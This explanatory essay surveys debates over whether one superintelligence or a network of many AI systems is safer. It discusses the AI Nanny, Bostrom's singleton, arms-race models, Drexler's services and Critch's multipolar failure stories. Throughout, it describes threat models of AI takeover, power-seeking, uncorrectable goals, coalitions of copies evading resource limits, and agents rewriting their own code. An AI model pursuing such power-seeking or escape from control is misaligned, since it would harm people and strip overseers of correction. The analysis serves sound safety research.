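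They admitted that the Internet of 2012 was badly suited to the task. People gathered with others who already agreed with them, short posts left little room for argument, and search engines showed users a comfortable view of the world. The proposal needed much better forums before the first powerful AGI arrived. It also needed protection against sabotage. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because users had got it to post racist messages. Giving more weight to popular users might not have helped, since a coordinated group can make its own members look popular.

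Even a well-taught AGI might learn what people approve of without caring about it, and use that knowledge only to win their trust. To address this, Goertzel and Pitt proposed designing AGI with a small set of stable top goals from which it would derive all its subgoals, though they accepted that other processes inside the system might still work against these goals. Their design also assumes a goal list that engineers can edit. A language model has no such list, so its developers have to instil values through training and then test whether they succeeded.

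Goertzel and Pitt also wanted an AGI to consult people and other AGIs whenever it modified itself. This would work only if the AGI had a strong built-in motive to consult. Consulting would also slow the AGI down. They thought the delay was worthwhile, but a rival that skipped the consultations would improve faster. In the same paper, they argue that governments are very unlikely to ban AGI, and that if one did, other countries would keep developing it. The proposal therefore depends on a slow pace that, by their own account, nobody can enforce.

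### Omohundro's ecosystem

Stephen Omohundro, a physicist and AI researcher, thought the number of systems mattered as well as their upbringing. In an interview published as *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* (Goertzel, 2011), he said he preferred an "ecosystem" of many systems of different types, each acting to preserve the values people care about. He thought a single ruling system could also work but seemed much more fragile, because mistakes in its design might quickly become irreversible.

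Programmers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt. They release it, see what goes wrong and fix it, which is possible only if someone still has the power to change it. A singleton can defeat every challenge, so if its designers left something important out of its goals, it would defend the faulty goals as firmly as it would have defended the right ones. In an ecosystem, other systems could refuse to trade with the faulty one, cut off its resources or shut it down, provided they did not share its fault.

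Omohundro compared choosing goals for the first intelligent machines to choosing a constitution. One possible rule would limit how much matter and free energy (energy available to do work) any system may use, and let it act freely within those limits. If a thousand systems each had at most 0.1% of the total, no single system could overpower the rest.

He immediately pointed out that small agents could defeat this rule by forming a coalition and overthrowing the whole order. In this example, 501 of them would hold a majority of the resources. Software makes the danger worse because a system can copy itself, and copies that share a goal can form a coalition without negotiating. The limit would therefore have to cover all of a system's copies together, and an enforcer would need to know which systems were copies.

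Omohundro's remedy was to build agents whose goals include cooperating within a defined social structure. Part of the alignment problem therefore remains, because an ecosystem meant to protect people from mistakes in the agents' values now depends on most of those values being right. The ecosystem still has an advantage over a single ruling system, which no other system could correct. Omohundro thought the subject needed far more research into possible forms of society and the game theory of each.

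### When a community can correct its members

One item on Goertzel and Pitt's list, a community of AGIs, builds on Omohundro's work. If the AGIs had roughly similar ethics and one of them went wrong, the others could bring it back into line. Goertzel and Pitt compare this to BitTorrent and Bitcoin, which keep working as long as most of their participants follow the rules. However, Bitcoin measures a majority by computing power, so a single AGI that acquired enough hardware could outvote millions of honest users.

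Members can police one another only if they can tell what the others are thinking. Goertzel and Pitt therefore favoured systems that store much of their knowledge in explicit form. Their ideal was Cyc, a long-running project that records common knowledge as logical statements, because copies of such a system could easily follow one another's reasoning. They noted that most researchers doubted such a system could reach AGI with a feasible amount of computing. OpenCog was to mix logic with less readable forms of knowledge, and would have needed a translation mechanism that nobody had yet built. Language models, which have since made the most progress, are much harder to inspect than either.

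Goertzel and Pitt's version also conflicts with Omohundro's. Similar members understand one another more easily and share more of their ethics, but they are also more likely to share a flaw, and a flaw they all share may look normal to them. Omohundro wanted systems of different types, which would make shared flaws rarer but mutual inspection harder. A working community would need members that fail in different ways but can still understand one another, and neither proposal explains how to get both.

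Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community offers no protection against a "hard takeoff", in which one member's intelligence rises very fast while its ethics change. A simple model shows that making the community larger would help little. Suppose there are *n* equally powerful systems, and one of them starts doubling its power every *d* days while the others stay the same. It matches all the others combined after *d* × log₂(*n* − 1) days. This takes about ten doublings with a thousand systems and about twenty with a million. A community of a thousand would therefore have about ten years to respond if the system's power doubled every year, but only about ten weeks if it doubled every week. The model also overstates the community's strength by assuming that its members can combine their power perfectly.

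Speed also threatens the human part of the network. In the interview, Omohundro liked Goertzel's idea that AGIs should absorb values by living within human culture, as children do. The culture that survives ought to be learnable, because every generation has had to learn it afresh and people have lost whatever they could not teach. But he expected AGIs to get faster quickly, and thought it might be hard to keep their development in step with society. If an AGI thought a thousand times as fast as a person, waiting an hour for advice would be like a person waiting about six weeks. People could then supervise only a tiny fraction of its decisions, and other AGIs would have to do most of the restraining.

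### The AI Nanny

Goertzel had meanwhile been considering a way to buy time. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes a machine that would watch over humanity while researchers worked out how to bring about a good singularity. It would have:

- intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes;
- connections to surveillance systems all over the world, and control of a very large number of robots;
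- fixed goals, which include ending disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that would threaten its work;
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand;
- a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence;
- a duty to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

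Ben Goertzel came to the idea of an AI Nanny reluctantly, because he hates bosses, and defended it much as people defend having a government. He argued that halting technology is impossible in practice and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. As technology advances, he wrote, people need less money and skill to do great damage, and human agencies will be less and less able to keep watch. He also argued that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good singularity.

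The Nanny would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Goertzel accepted that it would require something close to a world government. Either the most powerful countries would have to cooperate, or one party would have to install the machine without asking anyone else. The proposal brings back the single ruler for up to two centuries, so Omohundro's objection to such a ruler applies to it.

The safeguards are weaker than they look. The Nanny's inhibition against changing its goals would keep it loyal if it were designed well, but would also preserve any design mistakes. Goertzel required it to stay open to the possibility that it had misread its goals, but admitted that it could misread this requirement too. The protection for the majority depends on the Nanny's own estimate of what people would oppose if they knew about it. When its rule ends, control passes to another AI. The limit on its intelligence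 is the best feature because it might stop a bad situation from getting worse, but a machine that much more intelligent than people would already be hard to overrule.

Critics asked why the Nanny would not become a dictator, given Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this argument applies to systems competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no equals. Goertzel read Omohundro too narrowly, since resources help with almost any goal, including ending disease, whether or not there are rivals. If Goertzel were right, his answer would also count against a community of AGIs, because its members might compete with one another as rough equals.

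Omohundro agreed that the world would need a "global immune system" against dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology, but warned that it must not be so powerful that it becomes a problem itself. He hoped that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, would make this possible. But engineers can only prove properties they can state exactly, such as that a program never writes to a certain file. Nobody has yet found an exact way to state that a system built to protect people will never oppress them.

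In his 2013 abstract, Goertzel suggested that an AGI at the centre of the global brain could eventually serve as a "global AI nanny", and added that the caveats were as clear as the benefits. Such an AGI would be an obvious candidate for the role because it would already gather the world's information. The distributed route could therefore end in a singleton even if no outside system overtook the network.

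### Hibbard's objection: the largest nodes will be machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in the early 2000s that a network would acquire dominant members even if nobody planned it. His paper for a workshop on the global brain, *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, defines a network's diameter as the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. A network of *N* nodes with *k* links each has a diameter of at least about log *N* / log *k*. For eight billion people who each know 200 others well, this is 4.3.

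Any two neurons in a mammal's brain are about 2.6 links apart, from mice to whales, because neurons in larger brains have more connections. Hibbard explains that the distance must stay short because neurons can learn only if feedback arrives while the stimulus is still present. People cannot add connections as neurons do, since nobody can know many more than 200 people well. To bring the human network down to 2.6 links, each of the eight billion people would need about 6,400 close contacts. Hibbard concludes that a global brain can keep growing only if machines become its largest nodes. A single machine that knew everyone would put any two people two links apart.

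The mathematics supports this less strongly than Hibbard suggests. Making a network of people a thousand times larger would add only about 1.3 links to the average path. People also have memories, as he concedes, so they can learn from feedback that arrives late. And a large node does not have to be intelligent, since a telephone exchange connects millions of people but has no values to spread.

Hibbard's economic argument is better. It uses Metcalfe's law, which states that the value of a service is proportional to the square of the number of its users. If *N* users are split evenly between two services, the combined value is 2 × (*N*/2)² = *N*²/2, half the value of one service with all the users. Hibbard therefore expected intelligent servers to tend towards monopoly. This calculation holds only if users of one service can't reach users of the other, and open standards can let them do so.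 Email has many providers and no monopoly because messages pass freely between them. A distributed network of AIs would probably need similar rules to let people change providers without losing their contacts and records.

Machines of this size would have more influence than any person over the values of the global brain, even without using force. This is a serious problem for every scheme in which the network learns from human choices, because if one adviser helps billions of people choose, their choices partly reflect the adviser. Goertzel and Pitt even suggest that an AGI could moderate the debates that produce a consensus on human values, in which case it would help shape the values it is supposed to follow.

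Hibbard did not want to prevent large machines. Engineers can design a machine's values, whereas people have to live with the ones evolution gave them, so he saw a chance to create minds that promote human happiness and have no selfish values. He warned that companies and governments would have motives to build selfish machines, and wanted Heylighen's Global Brain Group to educate the public about the danger. His solution makes safety depend on aligning a few very large systems, just as it would depend on aligning a single system if one came first.

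### Merging with the machines

If people became part of the largest nodes, there might be no separate machines to dominate them. Goertzel later moved towards Heylighen's view and came to expect this kind of gradual merger, as he set out in *The Consciousness Explosion* (Goertzel and Montes, 2024). Goertzel calls the possible result a "mindplex", a group of minds with their own goals and memories that connect far more closely than people can. One member might put a thought directly into another, borrow its goals for a while or give it a copy of itself to consult. Several might fuse and later separate again.

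*Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that both the members and the whole could be conscious. That would weaken Spencer's case for putting individuals first, since the whole could then be happy or miserable too. Its interests might conflict with those of its members.

Merging can protect people only if their part of the combined mind continues to matter. Goertzel himself had reported the opposing argument in his essay on the Nanny. His friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, calculates that a grain of sand could in principle hold far more computing power than the whole human race. If machines came close to that limit, the human part of a hybrid would soon contribute almost nothing.

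Goertzel's timetable makes the problem more urgent. In May 2026 he debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme about the danger of extinction from AI, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Shapira asks what happens after the first human-level AGI, which Goertzel expects around 2029. Goertzel answers that a massive rise in capability would probably follow within six to twelve months. He expects that an AGI could make itself ten or a hundred times as efficient just by rewriting its software. He hopes it will choose to improve more slowly than it could, but people could hardly complete a comfortable merger in a year.

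Shapira also asked what would keep the peace among many superintelligent systems. He argued that their goals could conflict because they would all act in the same world. Goertzel dismissed this view as childish. He expected a mindplex to form because agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that compete and keep secrets. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that humans would benefit. Members of a cartel, for example, cooperate very well at the expense of everyone outside it. When Shapira pressed him, Goertzel agreed that a "malevolent mindplex" was possible and said that safety depended on building the first AGIs to care about humans and other sentient beings.

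He was most worried about the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people would use the machines for their own ends. He thought the realistic options for this period were a varied population of groups with their own AGIs or a few national leaders with one AGI each. He did not think a democratic world government was realistic in the next few years. In 2011 he had supported the case for a Nanny by saying that the world was moving unevenly towards greater unity. If his later judgement is right, only a unilateral takeover could install a Nanny soon.

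His theory is weakest for this same period. He told Shapira that he had a mathematical argument that a well-designed, compassionate superintelligence would probably keep its goals as it modified itself, but had found no such proof for a system barely as intelligent as a human. His team's experimental agents, called OmegaClaw, sometimes rewrite their own code until they stop working. The agents now test changes on a copy first. This is a sensible precaution, but it detects a broken program more easily than a gradual change of values.

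In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, published a few months later, Goertzel says that decentralisation is not automatically safe, because it prevents some failures but makes others possible. He also sets a lower standard for AI, which need not share all human values so long as it never destroys or cruelly harms humanity. An AI with very strange values might meet that standard. He would not count it as a catastrophe if people freely chose, over generations, to become something other than human.

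Goertzel prefers an open-source AGI that runs on ordinary computers around the world and has no central owner, which would make it harder for one company or dictator to seize control. He has a financial interest in this design, since he leads SingularityNET, which builds such infrastructure and belongs to an alliance whose digital token had a market value of $541 million at the time of the debate. He objects to OpenAI's plans partly because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train away its defensive habits. But anyone who copied an open-source AGI could likewise remove its compassion. Goertzel promises a cryptographic method to make such copying harder for adversaries.

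Goertzel also points out that inspectors would have no giant data centre to watch if an AGI ran on ordinary computers, and he uses this to argue against Anthropic's proposal to prepare for an internationally verified pause. If he is right, his design would also remove one of the few practical ways for people to stop AI development together, during the period he considers most dangerous.

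## Do many systems spread the risk or multiply it? The debate of 2008–2019

Goertzel's plan for an AGI without an owner works only if no single project gets far ahead of everyone else. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one project could get that far ahead. People now call their exchange the Foom debate, after a slang word for a sudden explosion of intelligence.

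### Could one project outrun the world?

Yudkowsky thought one AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or even hours. He compared such a project to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Each layer made the chain reaction stronger, but it still died out. Then, with one more layer, each fission set off slightly more than one other on average, and the reaction grew by itself. An AI that improves its own ability to improve itself might cross a similar threshold, and the project might look unimpressive until it did.

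Hanson saw intelligence as a huge stock of knowledge and tools, most of which any one project would have to get from others. A carmaker buys its steel, software and machine tools, and would fall behind if it tried to invent them all. A lone AI project would likewise have to improve faster than everyone else put together. Hanson also expected another great acceleration in growth, because farming and industry had each brought one. Bostrom, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, writes that humanity in early prehistory needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and the modern world economy does it every ninety minutes. Hanson thought the next economy might double every few weeks or months, but he expected it to spread across many owners, as farming and industry had.

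How far a lead puts a project ahead depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every *D* months and rivals copy the leader's methods after *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*. With a six-month lead, that factor is 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 64 if it doubles every month, and about 67 million if it doubles every week. So even if methods leak as Hanson argued, he could still be wrong about the outcome.

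Rivals often reach the same goal at nearly the same time. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) mentions that the first two patent applications for the telephone reached the office within three hours of each other. The two companies whose models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad did so in the same month. This supports Hanson's picture of closely matched competitors. But those models gained a wide range of abilities from one general training method, which fits Yudkowsky's view of intelligence better than Hanson's.

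Hanson also worried that people who expect the first project to own the future will have a reason to treat every rival as an enemy in a total war. Turchin and colleagues make the same point about AI races, and it holds regardless of who was right about speed.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is closer to Yudkowsky on this question. Bostrom argues that if AI moves quickly from human level to superintelligence, the leading project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and could use it to form a singleton. His earlier essay on singletons gives reasons to want one. Independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race they all dislike, since whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the rest, whereas a singleton has no rival to arm against. Bostrom adds that arms races are expensive even without war.

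He applies the same reasoning to space settlement, using a model of Hanson's in which colonists who burn up resources to travel fastest reach each new region first and leave little behind. He also applies it to evolution. Competition favours traits that help their bearers reproduce and expand, and there is no firm reason to think these will always be the traits people value. A singleton could change the conditions so that other traits succeed.

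The book develops this last worry in a chapter on multipolar scenarios, futures in which no single agent takes over. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary for an online reading group, outlines the argument. If machines can replace people cheaply, and governments regulate little but protect property strongly, then wages fall to about the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a person needs to live. The owners of capital, which includes the AI, receive all the income. Software can copy itself in minutes, so if each new copy has a claim on common resources, the population of digital minds grows until resources run short again.

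Expanding into space would not solve this. One member of the reading group pointed out that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that kept growing exponentially would eventually outgrow it.

Under that kind of pressure, minds that spend time on art, play or friendship might lose out to minds that only work. Bostrom imagines a highly sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from it. *Superintelligence 17* gives the economist Tyler Cowen's contrary view, that smart machines will always complement some human workers and that the rich will employ many others for personal services. That seems right for machines with gaps in their abilities, but it is much harder to believe of machines that can do everything a person can, including personal services.

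Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton has drawbacks. In a divided world, a badly run state loses people to its neighbours, copies their inventions or falls to an invader, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. None of this would correct a bad singleton, and effective surveillance might make it permanent. He suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies inside itself as a precaution, but that depends on the singleton being good, which is uncertain.

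He also expects one to form, partly because human groups have grown from bands to states to international organisations. This trend is weak evidence. In *pause at least after unipolarity*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1950 that the century would end with a world government, a global war or a collapse in population, but none of these happened. The participant also cites the researcher Richard Ngo's suggestion that rule by a single power may seem natural mainly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine.

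Speed creates a conflict within Bostrom's position. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another of the group's summaries, he thinks a slow rise to superintelligence gives people more time to keep control, but also makes a multipolar outcome more likely, which he counts as a disadvantage. A fast rise makes a singleton more likely but leaves people less time to keep control, which makes it harder to get the singleton's values right.

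### What Bostrom says of networks

The book covers the network route in only about two pages. According to *SRG 4*, the group's summary of those pages, Bostrom accepts that a large connected system of people might become superintelligent through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of pooling information. He names the Internet as a contender. He calls the result a collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that, as a whole, vastly outperforms anything that exists today across many general fields.

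He imagines a planet with seven quadrillion people. If one person in ten billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive at once. They might not make 700,000 times as many great discoveries, because each scientist can read only so many papers and the easiest discoveries are made first. Collectives do best on jobs they can split into parts and work on at the same time, and less well on problems that somebody has to understand as a whole.

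More importantly for safety, Bostrom warns that a society that is more intelligent by this definition is not necessarily better off or wiser. He describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". A world with superb engineering and poor judgement about what to build would still meet the definition.

He also doesn't think a network has to develop smoothly. In the passages that organism.earth collects, he imagines the Internet as a "virtual skull" that holds vast computing power and everything else an intelligence explosion needs, except for one ingredient. When somebody supplies it, the intelligence explosion begins. The network would be like Fermi's pile, but built by millions of people who don't know they are building it. The explosion would also turn a distributed system into something much more like a single mind.

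But Bostrom mostly treats networks as a stage on the way to machine superintelligence. Better organisations would speed up AI research, and *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* shows this with arrows from networks to AI and to brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) says the most attractive path may be to first enhance human minds and the institutions that make people collectively intelligent and wise. He doesn't expect this to let people keep up with machines. Smarter people would build superintelligence sooner, but he thinks having more competent people in charge would be worth losing some time. On this view, a global brain would be valuable as preparation for the single-system route, and only if its wisdom grew along with its speed.

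### Goertzel's reply

In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) objects less to a singleton than to the people who would build it. Bostrom had described an international project under extremely tight control, perhaps with its scientists in physical isolation, and had noted that all humanity could sponsor a project that employed a single scientist. Goertzel calls this attitude vanguardism. He quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who asks who will control the few and answers that those with guns and money will. If so, even a perfectly aligned machine might serve the wrong people.

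Goertzel also thinks the scheme could not work. Governments struggle to control even nuclear weapons, which need special materials and have little commercial use. AI has immediate commercial value, and in 2015 companies such as Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were already leading its development. Open-source work would at least draw on the insight of the whole world, and it would probably produce several AGIs that had to coordinate. Goertzel says that whether this prevents disasters better than a single project is open to debate, "though my guess is that it does", but he offers no further argument for the guess. He accepts that a terrorist group or dictator could adapt open code, but expects such groups to move more slowly than the main developer community. That delay is somewhat reassuring if the main community can build defences in time, but less so if a single attack could cause a disaster.

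Goertzel answers Bostrom's pessimism about machine goals more convincingly. Bostrom shows that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and Goertzel replies that nobody will pick one at random. People will build and teach the first AGIs, so we can infer little about which goals are likely from which are possible. This argument lowers the estimated risk from each machine, but by the same amount whether there is one machine or many.

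One of Goertzel's arguments supports Bostrom's case. Omohundro had claimed that advanced AI systems would tend to preserve themselves and their goals. Goertzel answers that in a struggle among powerful AGIs, the winners might be those that don't try to, because a system free to design any successor has more options than one whose successors must share its values. If so, competition would gradually eliminate stable values, including kind ones, as Bostrom feared. Goertzel avoids this conclusion only because he doubts that AGIs will compete very much.

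Goertzel prefers to think of intelligence as "open-ended", a term from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. In their account, many different agents settle their differences locally, form new groups and keep finding new goals, so it makes little sense to ask what fixed goal a global brain would pursue. That may well be accurate, but it gives people no assurance about its later goals. Goertzel observes that humans have not made ants obsolete. People might likewise survive among superior minds, but they might have as little say in what those minds do as ants have in where humans build.

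### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all then at Oxford, models the effects of competition before any superintelligence exists. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

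A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, and all have chosen the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team gains *es*δ/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by δ, so it loses δ/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

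With μ = 2 and complete enmity, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. Five teams choose *s* = 0.4, and the risk is 60%. With ten teams it is 80%. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win by skill alone, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Halving the enmity cuts the five-team risk from 60% to 20%, so making the teams less hostile can help as much as removing some of them.

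Making every team's skill public increases the risk, because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows and must take fewer precautions when the race is close. In the five-team example, this raises the average risk from 60% to about 67%. Openness between laboratories, which Goertzel wants for other reasons, therefore has a drawback.

Adding teams can lower the risk if enmity is very low and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner of a larger field tends to be more skilled and can be more cautious. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.1, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 39.4% to 37.5%.

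The model is a good account of why racing is dangerous, but it cannot settle whether one superintelligence is safer than many. It assumes that the first AI decides everything, so no other AI can contain a bad one. It also assumes that full precautions remove all risk, which makes a lone team safe because it has no reason to hurry. A real lone team might still make a mistake that it doesn't notice.

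### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needed to build a superintelligent agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes comprehensive AI services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. To develop a vaccine, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules, a third predict side effects and a fourth check the others' work for errors. People would choose the aim and decide which candidates to test.

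Such a system could improve very quickly, because some of the services would design better services. Drexler argued that this does not require any program to rewrite itself or have long-term aims of its own. The improvement would happen across a whole research industry, as it does now, with more and more of the steps automated. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could. Drexler also thought that people could make services check one another with little danger of collusion by giving them different training and information, and opposing tasks.

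This is probably the best version of the distributed route from these years. It explains how limits on each part are supposed to provide safety, and it doesn't need the parts to be good. It also gives people a definite job.

Customers may not want a collection of separate AI services, however. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that a system that chooses its own actions will usually outperform a tool, because it can decide what data to collect, what to compute and what to try next. It also saves its owner from having to manage thirty services. Turchin and colleagues conclude that AI services could eventually turn into dangerous agents or give rise to them. Companies now sell agents that operate other programs for their users, as Gwern's argument implied they would.

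Drexler accepted that people might build agents, but he thought a world that already had many powerful AI services would be better able to study and contain them. This works if the services come first and people use them for defence. If customers move to agents as soon as agents become reliable, there may be little time to build those defences. Agents can also have bounded tasks and deadlines, so some of Drexler's limits would still apply if somebody imposed them.

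### Four kinds of global solution

Turchin and colleagues start from a gap in most work on AI safety. A method that aligns one AI is a local solution. It does nothing about a careless laboratory in another country. A global solution has to make every AI on Earth safe, and they sort the candidates by how many AIs there would be:

- **No AI.** Governments ban advanced AI or cut off something it needs, such as the roughly 200 factories in the world that then made computer chips.
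- **One AI.** The first superintelligence prevents others from appearing, or countries cooperate to build a single one.
- **A net of AIs.** Many AIs balance one another and police any that go wrong.
- **Humans inside AI.** People become part of the system, for instance as software copies of human brains.

They reject a ban as unethical, because the world would lose AI's benefits, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build it is so strong. They also warn that planning a single AI to end arms races could itself start a war, a less familiar objection. If an American AI were meant to prevent China from building its own, China could regard that as an act of war. It might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, as soon as it learned of the plan. In favour of a single AI, they note that a project years ahead of its competitors would have extra time to work on safety.

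The net would protect people in two ways. Its combined intelligence would exceed that of any rogue member, so it could stop one as an immune system stops a cancerous cell. And because its members would have different goals, a mistake in one set of goals would not decide the whole future. Turchin and colleagues call a net that coordinates through constant negotiation and trade a "multipolar singleton". It resembles Omohundro's ecosystem but adds a way of policing its members. It needs members that gain from cooperation, a peaceful way to settle conflicts, and enough transparency for members to watch one another.

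They acknowledge that the net might collapse into war or into the rule of one member. A rogue could use the openly shared research to get ahead of everyone. It might not need that lead if it could kill everybody quickly with an engineered virus or a very large cobalt bomb. Starting many AIs at once as a backup does not solve the problem, because studies of "beneficial" computer viruses found that a second virus, released to disable the first, spreads less well and does harm of its own.

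The number of AIs matters too. Two dominant AIs might face each other as in the Cold War, several dozen would resemble today's nations, and billions, if none were far above human level, might live together much as people do. Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there were already about a hundred serious AI teams, with about ten large companies doing most of the research. They saw no need for more teams, since several AIs might already take off at once. More teams would also make it more likely that at least one was very careless.

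Oddly, their scheme lists a global brain of linked humans under "one AI". They treat it as a medium like a market or science, which has no goals of its own and grows everywhere at once, so it has no need for conquest. But markets have destroyed traditional cultures without anyone intending it, and such a medium might develop with the same disregard for human values. It might also give rise to one agent that improves faster than the rest. They raise a similar problem for humans inside AI, where a more powerful AI that no longer needs people could appear within the system. Bostrom calls this a second transition. They again propose an AI police, and most of the approaches they recommend, including Drexler's services, would help to supply one. People would have to accept a great deal of surveillance in return. It is unclear how much of that surveillance would remain under human control and whether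 the police would stay honest.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) returns to the same choice between one ruling AGI and a fairly stable balance among several. According to the essay, whether human values survive in the second case depends partly on how well alignment succeeds. A network can remain safe with some misaligned members, but not if all of them are misaligned.

### A calculation with five systems

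Suppose there are five systems, each with an independent 10% chance of failing dangerously. If any single failure is catastrophic, the risk of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, about four times the risk from one system. If the systems are equally reliable but the working ones can contain up to two failures, a catastrophe requires at least three. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%, and four or five add very little, so the total risk is about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the risk from one system.

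This changes if the systems share flaws. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five have the same fatal defect and fail together. For each system's overall chance of failure to stay at 10%, its chance of failing without the shared defect must be *q*, where 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 5.3%. The chance of three or more separate failures is then 0.13%, but the shared defect adds 5%, for a total of 5.1%.

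| A catastrophe requires | One system | Five independent systems | Five systems with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one failure | 10% | 41% | 27.5% |
| at least three failures | 10%, from its own failure | 0.9% | 5.1% |

A common-cause failure removes most of the benefit of having many systems, but in the first row it lowers the risk, because failures that happen together affect fewer of the possible futures. If the five systems always failed together, the risk in both rows would be 10%, because they would in effect be one system. Researchers have since measured how much the errors of different models overlap.

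Yudkowsky and Bostrom in effect assume the first row. They expect an AI that escapes control to grow so fast, or to strike so effectively, that the others cannot stop it. Omohundro, Goertzel and the supporters of a net assume the second, and they usually also assume that failures are independent. Which row applies depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, and that could differ from one danger to another. Five well-behaved AIs might stop a sixth from taking over the banks but be too late to stop it from releasing a virus.

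Both comparisons also assume that every system has the same 10% risk of failure, which the race model gives reason to doubt. If competition made each of five independent systems more dangerous, each one's risk could rise to about 25% before the chance of at least three failing reached 10%. That is a fair margin, but a hostile race among five teams could raise the risk beyond it.

Time may matter even more. The world would gamble on Bostrom's good singleton only once, since it would be stable afterwards, whereas a balance of powers has to hold every year. If the risk were 0.9% each year, with people replacing any systems that failed, the total would pass 10% within thirteen years and reach about 35% after fifty. To remain safer than a single system over the long run, a network would have to reduce its yearly risk over time.

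## How a network could itself lead to catastrophe: arguments of 2021–2025

The calculation with five systems counted only failures of individual systems. A network can also fail while every system in it does what its owner asked, much as drivers who all pick the quickest road can create a traffic jam. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers described several ways this could end in catastrophe. Competition might push the network towards an outcome nobody wants, interactions between systems might produce harmful behaviour that nobody planned, or people might slowly lose influence over a network that seems to be working well.

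### Companies that trade without people

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in March 2021. In its stories, AI leads to human extinction, but no single person or machine is the main cause.

The best-known story begins with software that studies a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost every industry automates. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities increasingly trade with one another because they can close deals fastest. Once robotic factories join them, this "production web" no longer needs anything from outside companies. Within a few years, most of its human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

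For a while, people are better off, because the web's companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies that leave regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. Antitrust lawyers have no case, because they would have to show harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

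Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then boom, and stricter countries must relax theirs or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, because whoever automates next gains a competitive advantage.

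Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter who carries out each step. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, it hardly matters who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and posts as tkgilbert, says such outcomes depend more on the structure of a market, including its regulation and unions, than on what any particular firm does.

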